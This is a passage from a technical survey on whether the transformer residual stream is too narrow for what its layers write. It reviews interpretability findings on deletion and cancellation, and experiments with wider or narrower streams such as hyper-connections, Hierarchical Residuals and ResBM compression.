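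Voita and colleagues found neurons that remove information from the stream as they use it. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 5,351 neurons that each respond to one word or a few variants of it. One detects "school" and raises the scores of likely next words, such as "district" and "girl", while lowering the score of "school" itself. More than 80% of these neurons lower the score of the word that activates them. Because the model has to predict the next word, keeping the current word in the stream after a neuron has used it may hurt the prediction more than it helps.

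Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one deletion from start to finish. They studied GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a stream of 512 dimensions, on 300 samples of its training text. To track how much of a component's output $b$ was still present in the stream $x$, they used the projection ratio:

$$\frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

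A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing of it is left along its own direction.

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads together removed about 91% of the earlier head's output by writing in the opposite direction. When the team kept that output out of the six heads' value vectors, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The removal therefore depends on those heads reading the output.

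This is good evidence that deletion happens, but it comes from one head in one small model. It also doesn't show that crowding causes the deletion. If GELU-4L has GPT-2's proportions, its first two layers write only 10 dimensions for each dimension of the stream, far fewer than a large model has written by its midpoint.

### Cancellation without a target

A layer can write against an earlier layer's output without deleting a particular message. Patrawala and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's total contribution and the previous layer's. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, so neighbouring layers in those families partly cancel each other. The researchers proposed that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, but they didn't test this.

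In ten gated models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (*Closed Gates Leak*, 2026) replaced what one layer wrote with a random vector of the same length, ran the next layer again, and measured how strongly it wrote against the replacement. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, the response to a random vector accounted for 55% to 70% of the cancellation. Another 26% to 41% came from extra opposition to the directions that the previous layer usually writes in, whatever the text. At most 12% was specific to what the previous layer wrote for that token.

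This happens because Swish dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a gated neuron with a negative gate value still has a small activation, opposite in sign to its up value. If the neuron writes in the same direction it read the up value from, it writes back a small negative multiple of what it read. Thousands of such neurons together weaken almost anything in the stream. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set these small negative values to zero in one MLP block, the cosine rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in one test and from −0.22 to +0.03 in another.

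Opposed writing is therefore weak evidence of memory management unless an experiment links it to particular content, as Janiak and colleagues' did. The weakening might still free a modest amount of space, whatever causes it. In five of the models, the next layer removed 14% to 24% of the previous layer's write, measured along that write's direction, and in four others it removed 1% to 5%. These figures leave out each layer's average write and a few dimensions that are always large. The average cosine between the writes of layers two apart was close to zero. Most of what a layer writes therefore remains after the next layer, which supports the premise that messages persist.

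### Old content in a growing stream

A message can also become harder to read because later messages are larger. In GPT-2 XL, the stream grows about 4.5% longer with each layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold in total. Components read a normalised copy of the stream, so a contribution of fixed size makes up less of what they read as the stream grows. At this rate, its relative size halves every 16 layers.

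Normalisation may be why the stream grows. To delete a message exactly, a component has to subtract it at its full size, but it reads only a rescaled copy, so it would have to predict the scale. Writing new content at a larger size is easier. The output weights of GPT-2 XL's heads increase with depth at about the same rate as the stream, which suggests that the model learned to do this. The stream grows similarly in most other models that researchers have checked, but in some it shrinks over part of the depth, so large-scale cancellation does seem possible.

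Unlike deleted content, old content that has been outweighed still occupies its direction, but it is too faint to interfere much with new content and is harder for later layers to read. At layer 40, the cumulative ratio counts a neuron in layer 2 as much as one in layer 39. For GPT-2 XL, that is misleading if no later layer has refreshed the early neuron's output or passed it on in another form.

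*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports a much larger loss. It calculates how a small change in the stream before a given layer would affect the final state, then computes the effective rank of that mapping. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 for the last layer alone and only 6.7 for all the layers together. For an untrained OLMo model, it was about 326 across all layers, so much of the narrowing must come from training.

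The paper concludes that this limits how many independent features can pass from the embedding to the output. That conclusion seems too strong. The calculation squares the size of each response before working out the shares, so a few very strong responses can dominate the result even if thousands of weaker ones still affect the prediction. It also describes only small changes around a particular state. The result does suggest that the final state depends very unevenly on the early stream, and that a model doesn't need to preserve every early direction equally well.

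### Narrow channels between heads

Even messages that persist may need few of the stream's dimensions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how attention heads in GPT-2 small pass signals to each other. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had shown that a head in layer 9 copies a name from the text, and that "inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 reduce its attention to the repeated name.

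Merullo and colleagues split each inhibition head's weights into 64 components, each of which writes in a single direction, and calculated how strongly each one feeds into the copying head. For most of the heads, one or two components stood out. In one head, the strongest was five standard deviations above the average. Removing one of these components usually weakened the inhibition by 7% to 14%. The signal was a position, such as "ignore the first name", and didn't depend on what the names were. It takes up only one or two of the 64 directions in which a head can write.

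They then designed a task that puts more strain on the channel. A text lists several objects, then lists all but one again in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. GPT-2 small did worse as the list grew. The researchers varied the signal across the three-dimensional space that the strongest inhibition components span, and recorded which object the copying head attended to. Each object had its own region of that space. The regions shrank as they added objects, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

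Setting the signal to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This is evidence that the channel matters, but users could not apply the intervention as a fix because it used the position of the right answer.

This is about the clearest known case of crowding in the residual stream, but it has little to do with $R$, because the crowding is in a channel that uses only three of the stream's 768 dimensions. A wider stream would help only if training also gave this channel more dimensions. However, the experiment can't rule out that training kept the channel narrow because other components needed the rest of the space.

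The narrow channels that Merullo and colleagues found are probably a small part of what the heads write. If each of the 12 heads in a layer used three directions, the layer's attention output would occupy 36 dimensions, whereas Wang and colleagues' figure of about 60% would put it at around 460. Merullo and colleagues also did not find such channels where one head writes into another's keys, the connection that induction heads depend on.

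### Counting circuits instead of neurons

The argument for a bottleneck treats every neuron as a source of messages that the stream has to carry. A theory of computation in superposition gives neurons a different role. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel asked how many small networks, or circuits, one large network can contain if only a few of them run on any input. Suppose each circuit has $m_c$ neurons per layer and needs $d_c$ dimensions of the stream, and at most $k$ circuits run at once. A large network with $M$ neurons per layer and a stream of $D$ dimensions can then hold about

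$$T \approx \frac{M \times D}{k \times m_c \times d_c}$$

circuits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without superposition, it could hold only $M / m_c$ of them, even with unlimited room in the stream.

The construction works as follows:

1. Each circuit gets its own randomly chosen subspace of the stream. Since there isn't room for all the subspaces to be perpendicular, they overlap slightly.
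2. Each neuron of a circuit corresponds to a group of neurons in the large network, and each large neuron belongs to many circuits.
3. When a circuit runs, the network averages over the group. A few neurons in it may be responding to another circuit, but their errors mostly disappear in the average.
4. The network writes the result back to the circuit's own subspace.

The main source of error is the overlap in step 1, which lets one circuit pick up traces of others. A wider stream makes the overlaps smaller, and more neurons spread the remaining interference more thinly, so both raise the number of circuits that fit.

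One layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and 768 stream dimensions. If each circuit uses 16 neurons and 4 dimensions and shares none of them, the layer has room for 192 circuits, whether we count by neurons or by dimensions. If circuits can share and ten run at once, the formula gives about 3,700. The formula leaves out constants that matter at this size, so this number illustrates the principle and isn't an estimate for the real model.

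Doubling the number of neurons doubles the oversubscription ratio $m$, and doubling the width of the stream halves it, but by the formula either change doubles the number of circuits that fit. T5-11B, for example, has 16 times as many neurons per layer as T5 Large and a stream of the same width. If the ratio measures load, each MLP block in T5-11B puts 16 times as much load on the stream, yet the formula gives the model room for 16 times as many circuits of a given size.

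In this theory, the number of neurons is part of the network's capacity, not a measure of demand. Since an MLP block has about $2MD$ weights, the capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. Bushnaq and Mendel argue more generally that specifying each circuit takes a certain amount of information, and a network can't store more information than its parameters hold. GPT-2 small and a version twice as wide both have an $R$ of 60, but the wider one would have room for about four times as many circuits.

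Part of the original calculation was wrong, because errors grew too fast from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) repairs it with a different arrangement, in which any two circuits share at most one neuron for each of their own neurons. The repaired version covers plain networks with no residual stream, where every layer has the same width $D$ and every circuit the same width $d_c$. If $z$ circuits run at once, the largest number that fits, even in the worst case, is about

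$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2\, d_c^2}$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Capacity still grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The separate roles of neurons and stream width, however, rest on the first version, whose authors say that the errors don't change its main conclusions much.

According to the second paper, the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits it can run grows only with the square of its width. The difference comes from errors that pass from one layer to the next, which first appear in the second layer. Toy models with a single layer of computation therefore can't show how much interference a deep network has to suppress.

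These results concern idealised networks without attention heads, and they assume that circuits tolerate small errors and that few run at once. Bushnaq and Mendel say that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in the way that would lead a model to learn such circuits. To tell how heavily a model's stream is loaded, we would need to know how many circuits the model contains, how large they are and how many run on a typical token. We can't work out any of these from its neuron count.

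## What happens when the stream is made wider or narrower

If the residual stream is too narrow for what the layers write to it, a wider stream should give a better model. Researchers can't test this just by raising d_model, because nearly every matrix in a standard transformer has d_model as one of its sides. Mak and Flanigan calculated that doubling the stream of a model shaped like GPT-2 medium, with everything else fixed, doubles its parameters and adds about 94% to the computation for each example. The larger model would predict text better whether or not the original stream was too narrow. Holding the parameter count fixed doesn't isolate the effect of width either, because the wider model must then have fewer layers, heads or neurons.

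Several newer designs avoid this by making the state carried from layer to layer wider than d_model, the width at which their layers compute. In a standard transformer, the two widths are equal. The residual expansion factor, $n$, is the width of the carried state divided by d_model. The layers have as many writing dimensions as before, so the oversubscription ratio falls from $R$ to $R/n$ with almost no extra computation.

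### Hyper-connections

Zhu and colleagues introduced hyper-connections in 2024. A model with hyper-connections keeps $n$ parallel streams for each token, all of width d_model. At every attention or MLP block, it does the following:

1. It multiplies each stream by a read weight and adds up the results, which gives one vector of width d_model.
2. The block processes this vector as usual and returns one output vector of the same width.
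3. The model mixes the streams, so that each becomes a weighted sum of all $n$.
4. It adds the block's output to every stream, multiplied by that stream's write weight.

If $X$ is a table with one row per stream, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ hold the read, mixing and write weights, then

$$X_{\text{next}} = B X + C\,F(A X)$$

where $F$ is the attention or MLP block. The weights are partly fixed after training and partly computed from the token's current state. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual stream.

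Suppose a model has two streams and doesn't mix them. One layer writes only to the first stream (weights 1 and 0), and the next writes only to the second (weights 0 and 1). A later layer with read weights 1 and 0 receives only what the first layer wrote, even if both layers wrote in the same direction. With a single stream, it would receive the sum. However, each read weight applies to a whole stream, so a layer can't take some dimensions from one stream and the rest from another.

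The mixing step can make training unstable, because the mixing matrices of successive layers multiply together. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model in which the combined matrices amplified signals up to 3,000-fold, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps. Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only doubly stochastic mixing matrices. These have no negative entries, and every row and column sums to 1. For example, the matrix

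$$B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}$$

turns streams that hold 3 and 1 in some dimension into streams that hold 2.6 and 1.4. The average stays at 2. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the signal can't blow up however many layers the model has.

In a test of the original, unconstrained version, Xie and colleagues found that learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, out of 0.027 for the full design. That result can't carry over to mHC. If every read weight is $1/n$, every write weight is 1 and the mixing is doubly stochastic, the average of the streams, $\bar{x}$, follows the ordinary rule

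$$\bar{x}_{\text{next}} = \bar{x} + F(\bar{x})$$

and each block receives exactly what it would receive in a standard transformer. In mHC, the extra width is useful only if layers also learn to read from some streams more than from others.

### DeepSeek-V4 with four parallel streams

Both DeepSeek-V4 models use mHC with $n = 4$, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The larger one, V4-Pro, has a d_model of 7,168, so it carries 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers per token from layer to layer. All its ratios are therefore a quarter of what they would be if the stream were 7,168 wide.

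| Active $R$ | Divided by d_model | Divided by the carried width |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, all head outputs | 741 | 185 |
| V4-Pro, after the output projection | 322 | 81 |
| V4-Flash, all head outputs | 494.5 | 124 |
| V4-Flash, after the output projection | 236.5 | 59 |

The lower ratios overstate how much the wider stream reduces crowding. Each attention or MLP block in V4-Pro still returns one vector of 7,168 numbers, and the model adds weighted copies of that vector to the four streams. For given write weights, a block can therefore write only to a 7,168-dimensional subspace of the 28,672 dimensions, and the next block reads a single vector of 7,168 numbers. The read weights in V4 also can't be negative, so a layer can't subtract one stream from another to isolate what an earlier block wrote.

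If we count each block's output by the width of the vector it passes through, as we do for Kimi K3's latent experts, V4-Pro's 122 blocks write 30.5 dimensions for each dimension of the carried state. With an ordinary stream, the same method would give 122.

DeepSeek changed much else between V3 and V4, so comparing these models' performance doesn't isolate the effect of the wider state. Measuring that effect requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

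### Hierarchical Residuals

The most carefully controlled of these experiments comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residuals*. Their design divides the layers into groups, four by default, and widens only the state that passes between groups:

1. At the start of a group, a learned matrix reduces the wide outer state to d_model numbers.
2. The layers of the group run as an ordinary transformer, with a residual stream of width d_model.
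3. At the end, a second matrix expands the result to the outer width and adds it to the outer state.
4. The model normalises the outer state, which keeps it from growing with depth.

Any of these changes might help by itself, so the team added them one by one. The models in the next table have 12 layers and a d_model of 768, and each was trained on 50 billion tokens. The loss is measured on text not used in training.

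| Model | Parameters | Loss | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 138.4M | 3.194 | |
| Normalisation between groups only | 138.4M | 3.171 | −0.023 |
| Full design, $n = 1$ | 144.3M | 3.157 | −0.014 |
| Full design, $n = 2$ | 150.2M | 3.130 | −0.027 |
| Full design, $n = 3$ | 156.1M | 3.124 | −0.006 |
| Full design, $n = 4$ | 162.0M | 3.125 | +0.001 |

Doubling the width helped more than any other single step, but more than half of the total improvement at $n = 2$ came from changes that did not affect the width. A narrower outer state, with $n = 0.75$, had a loss of 3.174, which is no better than normalisation alone, although the model had 4.5 million more parameters.

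The wider models also have more parameters, which could explain part of their advantage. Going from $n = 1$ to $n = 2$ adds 2.7% to the training computation. Judging by how fast the ordinary model improves with computation, that would lower the loss by about 0.005, a fifth of the observed drop of 0.027.

Another control supports the same conclusion. The team kept the matrices of the $n = 2$ model but removed the running sum in the outer state, so each group passed on only its own result. This model had as many parameters as the full one, but its loss was 3.162, slightly worse than at $n = 1$. With all 12 layers in a single group, no layer can pass information to another through the wide state, and the loss was 3.188, barely better than the ordinary transformer. This suggests that the extra width helps by carrying information between groups.

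The wide state also benefits from learned connections. When the team fixed the read and write matrices at random values, the loss rose from 3.130 to 3.161. Removing only the normalisation raised it to 3.155, still 0.039 below the ordinary transformer's loss. Extra width therefore helps even without normalisation, though the two work better together.

Across five model sizes from 70 to 626 million parameters, Wang and colleagues estimate that an ordinary transformer needs 1.30 times as much computation to match the $n = 2$ design at a loss of 3.00. This figure reflects all of the design's changes together. The step from $n = 1$ to $n = 2$ provided between 28% and 46% of the reduction in loss, depending on model size.

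The design also worked in a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. With $n = 2$, the loss fell by 0.018 and the average score on 12 tasks rose from 64.2% to 65.4%. There was no $n = 1$ version of this model, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from width.

### Whether deeper models gain more from width

$R$ grows in proportion to depth. If $R$ measured how much a model would benefit from a wider stream, widening should help deep models much more than shallow ones. Wang and colleagues trained models with 8 to 128 layers, all with a d_model of 512 and four groups. Their parameter counts imply an $a$ of 1 and an $m$ of 2, so each layer adds 3 to $R$.

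| Layers | $R$ of the ordinary model | Loss, ordinary | Loss, $n = 1$ | Loss, $n = 2$ | Gain from widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 3.473 | 3.440 | 3.420 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 48 | 3.322 | 3.286 | 3.264 | 0.022 |
| 32 | 96 | 3.179 | 3.141 | 3.129 | 0.012 |
| 64 | 192 | 3.056 | 3.020 | 3.002 | 0.018 |
| 128 | 384 | 2.977 | 2.939 | 2.911 | 0.028 |

The ratio rises 16-fold from the first row to the last, but the gain from doubling the width does not steadily rise or fall. With eight groups, the gain at 128 layers was only 0.014.

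The ordinary model benefited less from added layers at great depth. Going from 64 to 128 layers lowered its loss by 0.079, compared with 0.124 for the previous doubling. At 128 layers, using eight groups with an unchanged width brought the loss down to 2.915, and doubling the width brought it to 2.902. Normalisation and the new connections therefore account for about four fifths of the improvement, and the extra width accounts for the rest.

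The design widens only the outer state, so it isn't a clean test of $R$. In the 128-layer model with four groups, each group has 32 layers that write to an inner stream of 512 dimensions. That gives 96 writing dimensions for each dimension of the inner stream. The outer state receives only four vectors of 512 numbers, however deep the model is. Crowding within the groups could therefore have grown with depth without affecting the last column of the table.

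### Residual Matrix Transformers

Mak and Flanigan's design isolates the effect of width better in one respect, because widening the stream adds almost no parameters. They replace the stream vector with a matrix. Where an ordinary head multiplies its result vector by a large output matrix, theirs writes as follows:

$$X_{\text{next}} = X + \sum_{h} w_h\, r_h^{\top}$$

Here $r_h$ is the 64-number result vector of head $h$, and $w_h$ is a short learned vector called a key. Their product is a table whose rows are multiples of $r_h$, with the multiples set by the key. A later head reads the table by multiplying it by its own key, which gives 64 numbers again. A longer key makes the stored table larger but leaves the head's computation unchanged. The MLP blocks keep their large matrices and use keys only to read and write.

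Mak and Flanigan trained six models about the size of GPT-2 small, with streams of 384 to 4,096 numbers. The largest model had less than 1% more parameters than the smallest. Since the heads and neurons stayed the same, $R$ fell from 120 to about 11 as the stream widened.

The loss fell with every increase in width. The model with 4,096 dimensions matched the final loss of the 768-dimension model, which is as wide as GPT-2 small, using 25% fewer tokens and 23% less computation. At 768 dimensions, the new design and GPT-2 had similar training losses, 3.42 and 3.43, so the matrix form by itself seems to help little at this size. The gain from 768 to 4,096 dimensions can't be due to extra parameters.

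This is good evidence that GPT-2 small would benefit from a wider stream, though the benefit is modest given how far the ratio fell. The models were also small, and nobody appears to have repeated the width comparison at a much larger scale. The design is also slower to train. In a larger test with a stream four times as wide, each training step took 7.17 seconds, compared with 4.06 for the ordinary transformer.

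### Streams up to 16 times as wide

*Virtual Width Networks* (2025), from ByteDance, widens the state by up to eight times. The design resembles hyper-connections but divides the state into narrower segments. At eightfold width, it has 64 segments, each an eighth as wide as d_model. The layers read and write weighted combinations of segments, which gives finer control over what the state keeps. The state could hold the outputs of the last eight layers at full width, or of the last 64 layers if each were compressed to an eighth of its width.

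In a mixture-of-experts model with 0.8 billion active parameters, the loss after 500 billion tokens was 0.020 lower at twice the width, 0.028 lower at four times and 0.035 lower at eight times. Based on a line fitted to the three wide models, each further doubling lowers the loss by 0.0069. The first doubling lowered it by about three times as much, but it also introduced connections that the ordinary model lacks, so much of the 0.020 probably comes from the connections and not from width.

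ByteDance then trained a larger model, with 3.3 billion active parameters and eight times the width, on 3 trillion tokens. It reached the ordinary model's loss with 2.5 times fewer tokens. The gap in loss between the two models grew during training from 0.025 to only about 0.032, but loss falls slowly late in training, so a small gap corresponds to a large number of tokens.

*xHC* (2026) reports that ordinary mHC improves little with more than four streams. In a model with 10 billion parameters, the loss was 2.029 with one stream, 2.004 with four and 1.998 with 16. The paper attributes this to how layers write to the streams. Each layer adds the same vector to every stream with different weights, so additional streams mostly hold other weighted sums of the same few outputs.

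xHC gives the streams more to store. After each MLP block, it computes three more vectors by combining the block's outputs for up to the last 4, 8 and 12 tokens. Each stream that the model updates then receives its own mixture of all four vectors. With these richer writes, the 16-stream model's loss fell from 1.998 to 1.984. The improvement over plain mHC also grew as the number of streams rose from four to 16, which supports the paper's explanation.

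The full design keeps 16 streams but updates only four of them at a time, while every layer can read all 16. This brought the loss to 1.983 and reduced the extra training computation from 20.1% to 3.3%. In an 18-billion-parameter model, the average score over 12 benchmarks was 40.6 for the ordinary transformer, 44.8 for mHC with four streams and 48.8 for xHC.

Not all of this gain is due to width. The additional vectors also give the model a new way to move information between neighbouring tokens, which only attention can do in an ordinary transformer. They might help a model with a single stream too, but the comparison covers only models with at least four streams, so it doesn't test this.

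### Why the gains level off at different widths

Wang and colleagues say gains become small beyond twice the width, while ByteDance describes steady gains up to eight times the width. Their numbers differ less than their descriptions do. The next table leaves out the first step away from an ordinary transformer because that step always brings in other changes.

| Design and model | Width | Fall in loss per doubling |
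|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Residuals, d_model 768 | 2 to 4 times | 0.005 |
| Hierarchical Residuals, d_model 1,024 | 2 to 4 times | 0.012 |
| Hierarchical Residuals, d_model 1,280 | 2 to 4 times | 0.009 |
| Virtual Width Networks, 0.8B active | 2 to 8 times | 0.007 |
| mHC, 2.5B mixture-of-experts | 4 to 16 times | 0.003 |
| xHC, 2.5B mixture-of-experts | 4 to 16 times | 0.006 |

The models trained on different data, so small differences between rows mean little. But every row shows a fall of roughly 0.01 or less per doubling of width. In Hierarchical Residuals, much of this fall could come from extra parameters, since widening the stream also enlarges the read and write matrices. Virtual Width Networks adds far fewer parameters, so its small but regular gains are better evidence that width itself keeps helping.

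How well a design uses its width also matters. Wang and colleagues trained several designs on the same data with a d_model of 768. Going from two streams to four lowered the loss of mHC by 0.041 and that of Virtual Width Networks by 0.017. Their own design gained only 0.005 over the same range, but at twice the width it already had a lower loss than mHC with four streams. It reads the wide state through a full matrix, which can combine any of the dimensions, while mHC has only one read weight per stream. A design with such coarse control over what it reads may need more streams to get the same benefit.

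The number of writes also limits how much a wider stream can help. With four groups, the outer state in Hierarchical Residuals holds at most four vectors when the last group reads it: the token's embedding and the results of the first three groups. A state four times as wide as d_model has room for all of them without overlap. More width could hardly help this design unless the layers wrote to the outer state more often. The team tried states more than twice as wide as d_model only with four groups.

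### How far a model uses its parallel streams

A model with four streams may not store four streams' worth of separate information. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters to test this. They set two of the streams to zero at a given layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Then they restored one of the two and measured how much of that change disappeared.

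After two streams were removed, restoring one of them undid 58% to 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair. There was no pair in which both streams were necessary and neither was sufficient by itself. When streams 1 and 2 were removed, restoring stream 2 undid 81% of the damage, while restoring stream 1 undid only 58%. In the middle layers, the four streams formed two groups with similar contents.

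Some redundancy is expected because every block adds copies of one vector to all four streams. The carried state of such a model probably has less than four times the capacity of an ordinary stream, so dividing $R$ by four gives too low a figure. But this was one small model, and it passed the team's knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. A larger model trained on more text might use its streams in more varied ways.

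### Letting layers choose among earlier outputs

Another way to relieve a crowded sum is to stop adding everything together. Moonshot AI's researchers did this with attention residuals, the design that Kimi K3 uses. In the full version, the model stores the output of every attention and MLP block separately. Before each block, it combines the stored vectors as follows:

$$x_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} \alpha_{i\ell}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\ell} \propto \exp\big(q_\ell \cdot \text{Norm}(v_i)\big)$$

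Here $v_i$ is an earlier output, $q_\ell$ is a learned vector for block $\ell$, and the weights $\alpha_{i\ell}$ sum to 1. This works like an attention head over earlier layers instead of earlier tokens. A block can give almost all its weight to one output from early in the model, whereas in an ordinary stream it would receive that output added to all the others.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a deep model, so a version that uses less memory keeps one sum for each group of layers. Kimi K3 has eight such groups. If the groups are about equal in size, each sum receives an eighth of the model's writing dimensions, or about 109 active writing dimensions per stream dimension instead of 874. The number of stored sums grows as the token passes through the model, so there is no single carried width to divide by.

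Wang and colleagues included attention residuals in their comparison at a d_model of 768. The ordinary transformer reached a loss of 3.194, while the full version of attention residuals reached 3.157 and the grouped version, with four groups, reached 3.165. Both versions added only about 0.1 million parameters, so better access to earlier outputs seems to help.

The result also suggests that storage space isn't the only limit. The full version never permanently adds one block's output to another's, yet it did no better than Hierarchical Residuals with an unchanged width, and worse than Hierarchical Residuals with twice the width. It may be limited by how blocks read earlier outputs, since each block still receives one weighted average of width d_model.

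### Compressing the stream between machines

Other experiments test the same idea by narrowing the stream. Some developers want to train large models on computers connected over the internet, with each machine holding a few layers. Each machine must send the residual stream to the next over a slow connection, so a much narrower stream would be useful.

Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, compress the stream about 100-fold at each of these crossings. One of their models has 2 billion parameters, eight layers and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which 128-fold compression reduces to 32. At each crossing:

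1. The sending machine keeps the first 32 numbers of the stream.
2. A small network reduces the last MLP block's output to 32 numbers and adds them to the ones it kept.
3. The receiving machine expands the 32 numbers with another small network, and its first attention block reads the result.
4. The stream continues at its full width, but only the 32 transmitted dimensions keep their running sum. The rest start again from zero.

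If a layer writes four dimensions for each of the stream's 4,096, it writes 512 for each of the 32 that remain after compression. The models nevertheless learned to predict text. In runs with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters and at least eight machines, the loss was 0.24 to 0.30 nats higher than an uncompressed model's, and this gap stayed about constant in later training.

This gap is a serious loss of quality, several times larger than any gain from widening in the experiments above. It is strong evidence that models use far more than a few dozen of their dimensions. But a 100-fold reduction is nearly seven halvings, so the gap averages only about 0.04 nats per halving. If the stream were already overloaded at full width, one might expect a much larger gap. The compression networks may have reduced the gap by learning to pack the most useful information into a few numbers.

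Aboudib and colleagues also compared their design with one that passes the whole stream through the same small networks, with no direct path for any dimension. Both had the same number of parameters, but the one without a direct path did worse. They trained each version only once, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

### Models with narrow middle layers

*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose layers have different widths. Models that were narrowest in the middle worked better than models that were widest in the middle or at one end. In the standard version, the narrowest layer comes three quarters of the way through the model and is 30% as wide as the layers of a uniform model with the same number of parameters.

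These models had a lower loss than uniform ones at every size. At 2 billion parameters, their loss was 2.726, compared with 2.751 for the uniform model, and training took 2.5% less computation. This looks like evidence that a narrower stream is better, at least in the middle.

A narrow layer reads and writes only some of the stream's dimensions. The others pass it unchanged until a wider layer uses them again, so the stream keeps its full width. Wu and colleagues point out that their model is equivalent to one with a uniform stream as wide as its widest layer.

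The 2-billion-parameter uniform model has a d_model of 1,600. To match its parameter count, the variable-width model needs first and last layers about 3,000 wide, so its stream has nearly twice as many dimensions for most of its depth. Its average layer is 1,426 wide. With the same proportions in every layer, the variable-width model therefore writes about half as many dimensions per stream dimension as the uniform model.

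The experiment is at least as consistent with a wider stream helping as with a narrower one helping. It doesn't show which one helps, because the gain could also come from giving more parameters to the first and last layers.
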